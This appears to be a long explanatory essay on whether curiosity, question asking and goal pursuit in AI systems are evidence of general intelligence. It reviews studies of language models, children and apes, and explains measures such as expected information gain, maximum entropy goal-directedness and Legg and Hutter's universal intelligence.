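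Gemini 2.5 Flash answered related statements less consistently than people did. A person who agrees with one statement about a trait tends to agree with other statements about it. A standard measure of this consistency, which has a maximum of 1, was above 0.8 for people on all six traits but ranged from 0.29 to 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Wang and colleagues then adapted three experiments from psychology. In one, the models filled in the missing letters of a word and could choose to see the answer. They chose to see it in 70 to 80 per cent of cases, while people had done so in 37.8 per cent. In another, the models chose between two windows of an imaginary submarine, one with a few possible kinds of fish and one with more. All the models chose the second, less predictable window less often than people did. In the third, a ten-round conversation with a stranger, the models asked about as many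 questions as people do, though this varied somewhat between models.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models' behaviour confirms their questionnaire answers, but this is truer of the averages than of individual models. On average, the answers indicated a liking for knowledge and an avoidance of thrills, and the behaviour matched. Llama3-8B and InternLM3-8B had almost the same questionnaire scores for thrill-seeking, 4.18 and 4.13, but in the submarine task Llama was the most adventurous of all the models and InternLM hardly ever chose the uncertain window.

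*The Personality Illusion* (2025) found a similar mismatch for personality traits. Models described themselves consistently, but their descriptions did not consistently predict what they did in five behavioural tasks. *Metacognition of curiosity* finds that people misjudge themselves too, underestimating how strongly useless information will tempt them. But a person's self-report at least draws on a lifetime of being curious or bored, while a model may just be writing what a keen student would write.

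The style of a model's questions is no better a guide to its ability. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (Borah, Jin and Mihalcea, 2025) compared questions that people in 18 countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers with questions that six models wrote while playing people from those countries. LLaMA-3-8b, a small model, wrote the questions most like the human ones, and GPT-5 wrote the least similar. Further training on human questions closed up to half of the gap. A measure that ranks GPT-5 last and changes that much after a little extra training probably isn't measuring anything close to general intelligence.

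### What language models do when they can explore

Exploration tasks are more informative because a model has to act on its curiosity. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) used an alchemy game as its task.

In one experiment, 175 people and five models each had 144 turns to brew potions. On each turn, the player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe. Players were not rewarded for learning recipes or told about the final test, which covered all six potions and two new ones whose recipes they could infer from the others.

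People tended to work through the potions, learn the recipes and then rehearse them in rotation. They guessed correctly on 40 per cent of their turns and scored 64 per cent on the six familiar potions in the surprise test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game, but their scores dropped sharply in the test because they had kept brewing potions they already knew. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose potions in a more human way and made almost no mistakes on the six familiar potions in the test. On the two new potions, its score was close to, but below, the human average of 15 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly throughout, but improved greatly when Molinaro and colleagues replaced the potions with acrobatic moves and kept the game's structure the same, so one game is evidently too small a sample to judge a model's curiosity.

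Other studies also found weak exploration, with exceptions. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) tested models on a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. Most models did worse than people, but OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, did better. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave models up to 100 steps to explore three environments, with no task except to gather useful information, and found that open-source models explored little.

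In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) gave models ordinary computer tasks and put complete solutions where the models were likely to find them, to see whether they would use them. In everyday tasks such as managing email, the help page listed a command and stated that it would return the full solution. The model gpt-oss-120b saw this page in 97.5 per cent of its attempts but used the command in only 0.5 per cent, and it failed more than half of the tasks. In more varied technical tasks, models found the solution about 80 per cent of the time but opened or ran it in only 37 to 50 per cent of attempts.

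These results seem to contradict those of the word game, in which models usually chose to see the answer. The studies used different models and designs. Wang and colleagues asked the models whether they wanted to look, whereas Engländer and colleagues observed whether they would look unprompted. A model that accepts information when offered may never go and find any, and the unprompted search is what would count as curiosity in an animal.

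### When an able system shows no curiosity

A model may ignore a solution for reasons other than a lack of curiosity. It might treat the file as an answer key and leave it alone out of honesty, although Engländer and colleagues don't show that this happened. Perhaps more often, its training or settings suppress exploration. When they raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of technical tasks in which it used the solution rose from 11 to 37 per cent. On a set of programming tasks, removing a text-editing tool also made models more likely to investigate what they found. Neither change altered the models' underlying ability, so the lower figures understated what they could do.

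Training for quick success can have the same effect. Engländer and colleagues trained one copy of a model only on the everyday tasks and another on a broader range. On the everyday tasks, the narrowly trained copy succeeded at the first attempt 44 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the other copy, but it used the hidden solution less often (3.7 per cent compared with 6.3). A developer who looked only at first attempts would therefore choose the less curious copy, even though the broadly trained one did slightly better when given ten attempts at each task.

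Users also tend to want answers. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) sorted the questions that assistants asked in four collections of conversations, one of which was written by people. Only 17 to 28 per cent were curious questions, such as asking what the user was assuming. The rest mostly managed the task or kept the conversation going. Curious questions were more common when the user was discussing research or trying to learn something, and less common when the user had fully specified a task. An assistant that completes such a task without asking anything may still be able to investigate.

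The reward in Pathak and colleagues' formula falls to zero when the predictions are perfect, so a program that understood its surroundings completely would have no reason to explore them. A test for curiosity could therefore give a false negative for a very knowledgeable system, unless the observer finds something that the system doesn't already know.

### More telling signs

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, propose stricter tests. Schmidhuber is one of the authors. They argue that language models usually explore "stochastically", which means that they produce varied output without choosing actions in order to learn. Their four tests are:

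- The system predicts what an action will do before taking it, and testers check the prediction.
- Its predictions about new cases improve after it has made observations, and improve more than those of a copy that didn't make them.
- When two actions are equally useful for its task, it prefers the one that will teach it more, and it loses this preference when testers switch off the signal that rewards learning.
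- It keeps what it learned after testers clear its immediate context, the text it is currently working from, but leave its longer-term memory intact.

The third test comes closest to the ordinary idea of curiosity. It requires a measure of how much an action will teach, such as expected information gain (the average reduction in uncertainty that the action should bring). The fourth is more debatable, because someone with amnesia who forgets every conversation within minutes could still be intensely curious during each one. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a language model can improve its predictions within a single context, but count this as only part of curiosity. They also say that when a system's inner workings are unclear and nobody has tested it, its curiosity is unproven rather than ruled out.

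A system can pass all four tests without being general. The Mario program predicted the results of its actions, improved with experience, went where its predictions failed and stored what it learned in its network. It might well pass suitable versions of the tests, even though it could only play Mario.

Transfer to new domains would be stronger evidence of general intelligence. Pathak and colleagues took the program that had explored Mario's first level and put it into later levels without further training. On the third level it travelled an average distance of 319, while a program trained from scratch on that level, with the same amount of training, averaged only 12. The first program averaged only 32 on the second level, which takes place at night, and needed more practice there before its earlier experience helped. So its skill carried over to new enemies and layouts but not, at first,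 to a change of lighting. A person who has learned to explore one video game can apply much of the same method to a new city or a chemistry set.

Testers can also learn from when a system stops exploring. A system that leaves both the noisy television and a corridor it has mastered can apparently tell what is worth learning. But a system can also stop because it is stuck. When Pathak and colleagues gave the Mario program more practice on the third level, it reached a point that it couldn't get past, its curiosity reward disappeared and its play deteriorated, which they compare to boredom. The program had no way of detecting that there was plenty left to learn beyond that point. Testers can distinguish mastery from giving up by adding a surprise test like the one in the alchemy game.

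A stronger test would therefore put a system into several unfamiliar environments with no instructions, include some noise that nobody could learn to predict, and afterwards ask it questions it had no reason to expect. ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 games test some of the same abilities. Developers could still program a system to avoid noise, since a reward for learning progress already does that. Programming a sensible way to explore environments the developers had never seen would be much harder, so success across many of them would be better evidence of generality than any amount of curiosity in one.

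## Does asking questions show understanding?

To ask a question, a child has to realise that somebody else may know the answer, and find words for something she doesn't know. According to *Preschoolers' information search strategies*, asking questions is the last way of gathering information that children develop, after pointing and physical exploration. Some researchers believe that no other primate asks questions. If they are right, a machine's questions might be better evidence of humanlike intelligence than its exploration, since many animals explore.

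### Apes, a parrot and small children

*From where to what* (Poliva, 2017) says that nobody has reported a non-human primate asking a question, although apes have been learning sign language for fifty years. The claim goes back to Ann and David Premack, who taught a chimpanzee called Sarah to read and write about 130 words using plastic shapes. *Distributed Disconfirmation* (Holbo, 2016) quotes their later remark that Sarah never delayed a trainer's departure by asking where the trainer was going or when she would be back. Sarah did sometimes take the trainers' plastic words, repeat their questions and then repeat her own answers. Holbo also quotes the music scholar Joseph Jordania, who reviewed published conversations with apes and concluded that only the humans asked questions.

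Sarah's training may explain part of this. In *Teaching Language to an Ape*, Premack and Premack (1972) describe teaching her their question mark by placing it between two objects and having her replace it with the word for "same" or "different", so to Sarah it was a blank to fill in. The Premacks thought they might prompt her to ask a question by taking away something familiar, such as her daily food, but they never tried it because it was easier to teach her to answer.

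It is also hard to say what counts as a question. Holbo notes that we could translate a hungry cat's miaow as "Where is dinner?", "Give me dinner!" or "I'm hungry", and he distinguishes asking someone to do something from asking someone to tell you something. Apes often ask people to do things. In *Sign Language Studies with Chimpanzees in Sanctuary*, Jensvold, Dombrausky and Collins (2023) sorted 131 utterances by two signing chimpanzees, Tatu and Loulis, and classed 25.9 per cent as requests. Their examples are requests for food or for an action such as grooming. They also say that signing chimpanzees use the eyebrow movements that mark a question in American Sign Language.

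One morning Tatu signed the name of Dar, a chimpanzee she had grown up with, who had died nearly four years earlier. Her puzzled caregiver signed the name back, and Tatu repeated it. If a child had done this, many adults would have taken it as the question "Where is Dar?" The caregiver wondered whether Tatu had dreamt about him.

Lana, a chimpanzee who used a keyboard of symbols in the 1970s, is a clearer case. *The Foundations of Primate Intelligence and Language Skills* (Rumbaugh, Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues, 2010) reports that she began asking for the names of things although nobody had ever rewarded her for asking. In one session in May 1974, she watched a trainer put a sweet in a cardboard box. She knew the symbols for "can" and "bowl" but not for "box". She asked for the can and then the bowl, but both were empty. Then she asked the trainer for the "name-of this". He told her, and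 she used the new word to ask for the box and ripped it open.

Lana wanted the sweet, so she wasn't asking purely out of curiosity. But she did ask someone for information, and she used the answer. Poliva's statement therefore seems too strong, though the evidence suggests that apes rarely ask for information.

The other famous case is Alex, a grey parrot whom the psychologist Irene Pepperberg trained for thirty years. Alex once looked in a mirror and said "What color?", and he learned the word "grey" after hearing the answer six times. Some writers call this the first question asked by a non-human animal. But trainers had often asked Alex about the colours of things, and he sometimes practised words when he was alone, so he may just have been repeating a familiar phrase. Herbert Terrace, who ran the project with the chimpanzee Nim, believed that Alex performed by rote. A single remark can't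 settle whether Alex understood what he was asking, and the evidence would be stronger if he had regularly asked about unfamiliar things and then applied the answers to other things.

In a diary study cited by *Young Children's Directed Question Asking in Preschool Classrooms*, parents of children aged one to five reported that their children asked an average of 76 questions an hour in conversations with adults at home. But many of children's questions may not be very original. *Seeking New Information With Old Questions* (Liquin, Rhodes and Gureckis, 2025) cites an analysis of 333 questions from two children aged two to three, which found that about 90 per cent were small edits of something the child had already said or heard. For instance, "Where can he park?" combines two patterns the child had used before, one for asking where something can park and one for asking where "he" can do something.

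A program that put new words into old patterns could therefore produce much of what a toddler asks. It would be harder to imitate how people choose which question to reuse. Liquin and colleagues showed adults and children aged five to ten another person's question, then let them ask about a set of partly hidden monsters. Both groups reused the question more often when it would be informative in the new situation.

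Even in children, the connection between asking and thinking is uncertain. *What makes this a wug?* points out that researchers usually answer children's questions, so they can't tell whether a child benefits from asking or only from hearing the answer.

### How much a question is worth

To compare questions, researchers need a measure of how good they are. Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2017), in *Question Asking as Program Generation*, use expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty that a question should bring. The formula is

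EIG = H − Σ P(y) × H(y)

where H is the uncertainty before the question, P(y) is the probability of the answer y, and H(y) is the uncertainty that remains after that answer. The sum covers all possible answers. When N possibilities are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ N bits, which is the number of times we would have to halve the list to be left with one.

Suppose a player is thinking of one of 16 animals, all equally likely. The uncertainty is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. If eight of the animals live in water, the question "Does it live in water?" leaves eight possibilities whichever way the player answers. That is 3 bits of uncertainty, so the question yields 1 bit.

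"Is it the tiger?" separates one animal from the other 15. A yes has a 1 in 16 chance and leaves no uncertainty, while a no has a 15 in 16 chance and leaves log₂ 15, or about 3.91 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is about 3.66 bits, so the question yields only about 0.34 bits. A player who can always halve the list needs four questions, while one who names the animals one by one needs between eight and nine on average. Young children often name them one by one, according to Liquin and colleagues, and their questions become more informative between the ages of five and ten.

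Questions with more than two possible answers can yield more than one bit of information. If a monster has one, two or three legs with equal probability, asking how many it has yields log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Asking "What is two plus two?" yields no information, because the answer doesn't rule out any monsters.

A short program can play the animal game perfectly. Using a table of the animals' features, it counts how many of the remaining animals have each feature and asks about the one that comes closest to splitting them in half. If the rules let it number the animals and ask "Is it one of the first eight?", it can always find the answer in four such questions, without the table or any other information about the animals. Efficient questioning within a fixed set of possibilities is therefore poor evidence of general intelligence.

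The measure also requires somebody to supply the possibilities and their probabilities. A doctor who hasn't thought of a rare disease can't work out how much a question about it would reveal. To judge what a machine's questions show, we need to know how much of this work somebody else has done. The machine may be filling a gap that its task defines, noticing that the task is ill-defined, or raising a question nobody posed.

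### Filling a gap that the task defines

Rothe and colleagues studied how people ask questions using a version of Battleship. Players saw a partly uncovered six-by-six grid and asked a question to help them find the hidden ships. The researchers translated the questions into short programs, which let them calculate each question's expected information gain. "What is the top-left corner of the red ship?" can have up to one answer for each square, so it can yield up to about 5 bits of information.

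The same building blocks can also be combined into questions that nobody has asked, and Rothe and colleagues built a model to predict how often people would ask each one. Their system could form questions easily, but some were grammatical but useless, such as a program that adds one and one. The researchers therefore had to add a feature to the model that marks whether a question refers to the game board.

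*Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (2024) applied language models to the game Battleship. Its method draws a batch of candidate questions, calculates how informative each would be, and asks the best one. This selection can make a poor questioner look good. If only one candidate in ten is good, a single draw succeeds 10 per cent of the time, but a batch of twenty contains at least one good question 88 per cent of the time. An observer who sees only the chosen question can't tell how many bad ones the system discarded.

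*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) made the game more like a conversation and enlarged the board to eight squares by eight. On each turn, a "Captain" decides whether to ask a question or act on what is already known, and a "Spotter", who can see the whole board, answers. The Spotter may give only one of two answers. Without that limit, the Captain could ask for a description of the entire board in one question. The Captain has to weigh learning more against acting now, which the animal game doesn't require, but the rules still define what is unknown.

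*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested whether language models could identify a single missing fact in logic puzzles, planning problems with a partly unknown starting situation, and school mathematics problems written in words or as equations. In a simple mathematics problem of this kind, Anna might buy some apples at £2 each and have £5 left, and the model would have to work out how much she started with. The right question is how many apples she bought. Asking the price would be useless, because the problem already gives it.

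Li and colleagues found that models had trouble identifying the right question to ask even when they could solve the complete version of the problem. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the result is weak evidence about what the best models can do now. It does suggest that answering and asking are partly separate skills, and that a high score on ordinary exam questions doesn't guarantee the ability to ask good ones. Similarly, both children and adults find it easier to pick an informative question from a list than to think of one.

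A model could also pass QuestBench without being general. When a problem is already written as equations, a program can check each unknown quantity in turn to see whether knowing it would settle the answer. When a problem is in ordinary English, the program must first translate it into equations. This takes more understanding, but language models could do it for school mathematics well before anyone seriously claimed they were AGIs.

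### Noticing that a task is ill-defined

Outside such tests, nobody tells an assistant that a fact is missing. A customer might ask for "the red mug" without realising that the shop has two. The assistant has to notice that the request fits both before it can ask which one the customer wants.

Language models have often guessed what an ambiguous question means instead of asking. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models asked for clarification less often than people did and answered one interpretation of the question. It also cites a 2024 finding that models tend to assume a shared understanding where people would check.

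*EgoUseBench* (November 2026) suggests that this habit has persisted. In this test, an agent carries out a user's requests on a website while receiving first-person images. In one set of 28 tasks, the request is ambiguous and the agent may need to ask what the user means. Four models (Terra, Gemini, Doubao and DeepSeek) attempted each task once, and 78 of the 112 attempts ended with the right item selected. Reviewers then examined the successful attempts to see what information the agent had when it made its choice.

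In 69 of the 78 successes, at least two plausible readings of the request still pointed to different items. The agent had received a clarifying answer in three cases, and in three more the evidence had made a question unnecessary. The reviewers couldn't classify the remaining three. A tester who looked only at results would therefore report a 70 per cent success rate on tasks designed to test clarification, even though nearly nine in ten of the successes were guesses.

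The agents may have noticed the ambiguity and guessed anyway, especially if a wrong choice seemed easy to undo. A person might do the same when a friend's request is unclear but one reading seems much more likely. Testers could ask the agent after each attempt whether it had considered another reading, though it might make up a plausible answer. A better check would be to make mistakes more serious and see whether the agent starts asking questions.

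Counting a program's questions doesn't show whether it understands, because a program that asks "What exactly do you mean?" after every request will never miss an ambiguous one. Testers can detect this by including clear requests and counting the unnecessary questions. *When to Ask, When to Answer* uses a stricter standard, under which a question is worth asking only when the answer will change the result. If two red mugs would suit a customer equally well, an assistant has no reason to ask which one they want.

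### How training changes the number of questions

Whether a model asks a question also depends on how heavily training penalises asking. Suppose an assistant estimates a 70 per cent chance that the customer wants the larger mug. If training deducts 10 points for a wrong purchase, guessing loses 3 points on average. The assistant does better by asking if training deducts 1 point for a question, but better by guessing if it deducts 5, perhaps because users find questions annoying. Training could therefore produce either habit in the same model, with the same knowledge and the same awareness that the request is ambiguous.

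An experiment in *When to Ask, When to Answer* comes close to isolating this effect. The task was to work out which object a person is referring to. The researchers left a language model unchanged and used reinforcement learning to train a small additional program that chooses the model's next action, such as asking a question. The combined system was better at choosing the right number of questions than systems trained with two established methods. It had improved at the skill of knowing when to ask, but the language model inside it had learned nothing new about the world and could reason no better than before.

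A developer can change how many questions an agent asks even without training it. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) includes written instructions for a model that decides whether an agent should ask the user something. The instructions allow only one concise question about what the user wants, and forbid repeating a question or asking for anything the agent could look up. Someone who saw only the conversation might think the agent was being considerate of the user's time, because they wouldn't see the few lines of instructions that produced this behaviour.

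An absence of questions is just as ambiguous. A model may ask nothing because it found the answer itself, because its developers discouraged questions, or because it didn't notice that anything was missing. Sarah the chimpanzee had spent years earning rewards for answers, and many language models were trained similarly. An observer who treats their lack of questions as a lack of understanding therefore risks a false negative.

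### Raising a question nobody posed

People sometimes ask about things that no task required them to consider. A bookkeeper who only has to add up the invoices might ask why one supplier always charges round numbers. Scientists do this on a larger scale when they choose a research problem.

This kind of question is the easiest to fake if we only count questions, since a developer can tell a model to end every reply with a thoughtful one, but the hardest if the questions have to be good and the system has to find them itself. The system then has no list of possibilities from which to calculate expected information gain, and no missing quantity to search for. It has to recognise that something is odd or unexplained, that it matters, and that someone could find out the answer. To do this in many unrelated fields, it would need to know a good deal about each of them.

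Battleship, QuestBench and EgoUseBench don't measure this ability. In the first two, the designers decide in advance what is missing. EgoUseBench comes closer because the agent has to notice the ambiguity, but the designers put it there.

Such a test is difficult to build in advance. Suppose a tester alters a year of temperature records to look as if someone had moved the thermometer into the sun in June, then gives them to a system and asks only for monthly averages. A system that asks about the sudden jump has noticed something its instructions didn't mention. That is impressive, but the tester had already thought of the question. Developers who learned about the test could train their systems to look for sudden jumps, and the next version would pass because of that training.

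Testers could instead let a system work for several months in different fields, keep every question it asked, and judge the questions afterwards. Experts would rate the questions without knowing whether each came from a person or a machine. Researchers would then try to answer a random selection, to see whether the answers changed what anyone believed or did. Keeping every question would stop a company from showing only the best ones. The test would be slow and expensive, and experts might dismiss a good question because it sounded strange.

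Testers should also watch what the system does with the answers. When Lana learned the word for "box", she immediately used it to get the box. If a system asks a clever question, receives a surprising reply and carries on as before, we have little reason to think it understood the question.

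## Does pursuing goals show general intelligence?

Lana the chimpanzee's requests all make sense as attempts to get the sweet. Her behaviour was goal-directed, which means that supposing she had a goal explains and predicts it well. Pursuing a goal while circumstances keep changing requires planning and a good deal of knowledge about the world. Goal-directedness therefore seems a reasonable sign of general intelligence, but relying on it is a problem because people see goals almost everywhere.

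### Triangles, toy vehicles and thermostats

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle, and asked them to write down what happened. Only one student described just the shapes. Almost all the others told a story about people, often with the large triangle as a bully. Such a story is probably the easiest way to remember which shape went where. But the shapes had no goals, because Heider and Simmel had moved them frame by frame.

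The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined machines that would give the same impression without an animator. One machine in his book *Vehicles* (1984) has two light sensors at the front and two motors, each driving a wheel. More light on a sensor makes the motor connected to it run faster. If each sensor controls the wheel on its own side, a lamp on the left speeds up the left wheel, and the vehicle swerves right, away from the lamp. If the wires cross, the vehicle turns towards the lamp, speeds up as it gets closer and hits it. Braitenberg called the first behaviour fear and the second aggression. He warned that people who see only the behaviour tend to imagine a more complicated mechanism than the one inside.

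The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that describing a system as having goals could be useful even when its mechanism is simple. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. We take the physical stance when we use the laws of physics. We take the design stance when we rely on what the thing is for, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing how it works. We take the intentional stance when we treat the thing as a rational agent and predict that it will do whatever makes sense given its beliefs and desires. For Dennett, we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

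The intentional stance correctly predicts what a thermostat will do. If it "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees and "believes" it is at 17, it will turn on the heating. But the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, turn on the heating" is just as short and accurate. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) reports that Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance, and contrasts it with a falling stone. We could say that the stone wants to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws predict the whole path directly.

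AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, has a part that picks a move from the current position without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this part would be mostly a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts its play quite well. The intentional stance is therefore much more useful for AlphaGo than for a thermostat. Yet AlphaGo can only play Go, so a system can have an obvious goal and still be completely narrow.

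### Comparing a goal with a set of reactions

Orseau and colleagues tried to replace the observer's impression with a calculation. They moved a triangle around a small maze containing four coloured balloons and compared two explanations of each path. The "device" explanation is that the triangle merely reacts to what is in front of it and to its own last move. The "agent" explanation is that it is heading for one of the balloons and usually takes one of the best available steps. The calculation divides each explanation's probability among all the reactions or goals it allows, so an explanation that could have fitted almost any path gains little support from fitting the actual one.

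They started from even odds and updated them with Bayes' rule. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each explanation assigned to the path. A lower number means a better explanation, and a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Path of the triangle | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
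| Reaches a balloon by a roundabout route | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct path makes the agent explanation about 940 times as probable as the other. The roundabout route is even stronger evidence of a goal, although it took 66 steps when 36 were enough. That balloon was hard to reach, and simple reactions would seldom lead there. An observer who accepted only efficient routes as evidence of a goal would have missed it.

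The fourth path shows how much the result depends on the observer's assumptions. Orseau and colleagues got the figure of 30.3 by allowing the agent to change goals occasionally. When they assumed that it kept a single goal throughout, the figure rose to 92.1, which strongly favoured the device explanation. The result also depends on which goals the observer considers. If the triangle had been looking for a particular patch of floor, a calculation that included only balloons as possible goals could have classed it as a device.

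### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness. The observer proposes a goal and works out how a system with that goal would behave at each possible level of competence, assuming as little else about it as possible. The observer then picks the level that best fits the actual behaviour, and the score is the improvement in prediction over random guessing. For a single choice, the formula is

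MEG = Σ p(a) × ln( q(a) / (1/n) )

where p(a) is how often the system takes the action a, q(a) is the probability that the best-fitting version of the goal gives to that action, and n is the number of possible actions. The sum covers all the actions.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse with a piece of cheese on its left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best-fitting model of a cheese-seeking mouse does the same, while random guessing gives each direction 50 per cent. The score is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or 0.376 − 0.183, which is about 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score ln 2, about 0.69, and one that moved at random would score zero. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to arise by chance.

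We can apply the same calculation to the thermostat, which has two actions, on and off. If only one is right each time and the thermostat always takes it, it scores 0.69 per decision, or 69 over a hundred decisions. The total grows because the score measures the evidence that the behaviour isn't random, and a longer record contains more evidence. The thermostat's score shows that it reliably controls the temperature, but not whether it could do anything else.

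MacDermott and colleagues also tested how the score changes with the difficulty of the goal. In a small grid with a cliff along one edge, they enlarged the area that counted as success. The score for reaching that area fell because more ways of behaving now led there. Reaching an easy goal is therefore weak evidence of purpose, even if a system does it every time.

The score also depends on which outcomes the observer thinks to measure. Any system that always responds in the same way to the same input is fully goal-directed towards its own outputs, so it would be pointless to ask whether a language model has the goal of writing the text it writes. A system may also score low because it is pursuing something nobody measured. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't show that the system has none. Their method also requires the observer to try out different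 behaviours in the system's surroundings, so someone with only a transcript can't use it.

### Agency and the observer's frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any judgement of agency depends partly on the observer. They start from a common account on which a system has agency if it has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions in light of that goal. They argue that an observer can't check any of these four conditions without first making a choice that the system's behaviour doesn't settle. They call the set of four choices a reference frame.

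Even simple objects can be described as having goals. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", and a rock behaves exactly as if it wanted to convince everyone that it was a rock. To dismiss these goals as meaningless, we need a further principle, such as preferring simple explanations or asking whether assuming a goal helps us predict anything.

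Whether a language model appears to pursue a goal depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. Suppose a programmer puts a model inside a loop that sends back every failed attempt with the words "try again" until the code works on the fortieth attempt. The model and loop together pursued one goal through 39 failures, but the model alone answered forty separate requests. Developers call the software around a model a harness. Here the persistence comes from the harness, so an observer who attributes it to the model is mistaken about where the goal is.

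Agency can depend on a frame of reference without being a matter of taste. A car's speed also depends on what we measure it against, but whether the car broke the speed limit is still a matter of fact. Physicists, however, have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues haven't yet defined their frames mathematically and leave open how to choose a good one. For now, someone who claims that a system has goals should at least state where the system's boundary lies and what would count as not having goals.

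### Universal intelligence

A machine with one goal can get top marks on all these measures. In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) instead measure the range of goals an agent can achieve. They define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and then turn this definition into a formula.

In their framework, the agent sends actions to an environment, and the environment returns observations and rewards. A reward is a number that indicates how good the agent's current situation is. In one sense the agent always has the same goal, to collect as much reward as possible. But the environment can give reward for winning at chess, finding food or solving a puzzle, so in practice the goal can be almost anything. The universal intelligence of an agent is

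Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's score.
- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
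- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earned the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing in the others would score about 0.001. An agent that earned half the reward in all three would score about 0.079, roughly eighty times as much.

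Deep Blue plays superb chess but does badly on Legg and Hutter's measure, because chess is a fairly complex environment with a small weight and Deep Blue earns little reward in any other. They rank it below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, because that program can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. Better agents remember more and look further ahead. In one of their examples, an agent at a playground can rest for a small reward or climb a slide for no immediate reward. Sliding down then earns sixteen times as much as resting would, but an agent that considers only the next reward never chooses to climb.

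The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter consider this preference for simplicity part of intelligence, and they give simple environments more weight so that agents with it do well on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their use of a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. The weights also vary with the programming language, which partly determines the length of the shortest program. Legg and Hutter expect the difference in length to be small for reasonable languages, but a difference of ten bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

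Nobody can compute the score exactly, because finding the shortest program for an environment would mean ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of those would run for ever, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only asymptotically computable, which means that a calculation can approach the answer but never reach it. A practical test has to use a finite sample of environments, so it faces the same problem of inference as any other behavioural test.

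Universal intelligence also differs from AGI as most people define it. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory input. A system could match people at law, medicine and plumbing without performing well across arbitrary computable environments. Still, the formula accounts for breadth, which the other measures leave out, because an agent can't get a high score by pursuing only one goal well.

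### Do language models try as hard as they can?

Legg and Hutter's score mixes ability with effort. An agent that could win a game but didn't bother would get the same reward as one that couldn't. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use the abilities and resources it has to achieve a goal that someone gives it:

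GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

Here R is the system's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the result it would get if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm, and the model can measure well enough to reach 17 cm, but its towers average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75. A model that was bad at measuring could still score 1 if it made full use of the ability it had.

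Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, with 30 attempts at each setting. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and a model could measure them any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of around 10 per cent. The researchers first tested each model's skills separately, such as finding the height of one block. Then they gave it a larger task that needed those skills, such as building the tallest tower, and compared its result with a simulation of what a model with those skills should achieve. In some tasks they also replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia.

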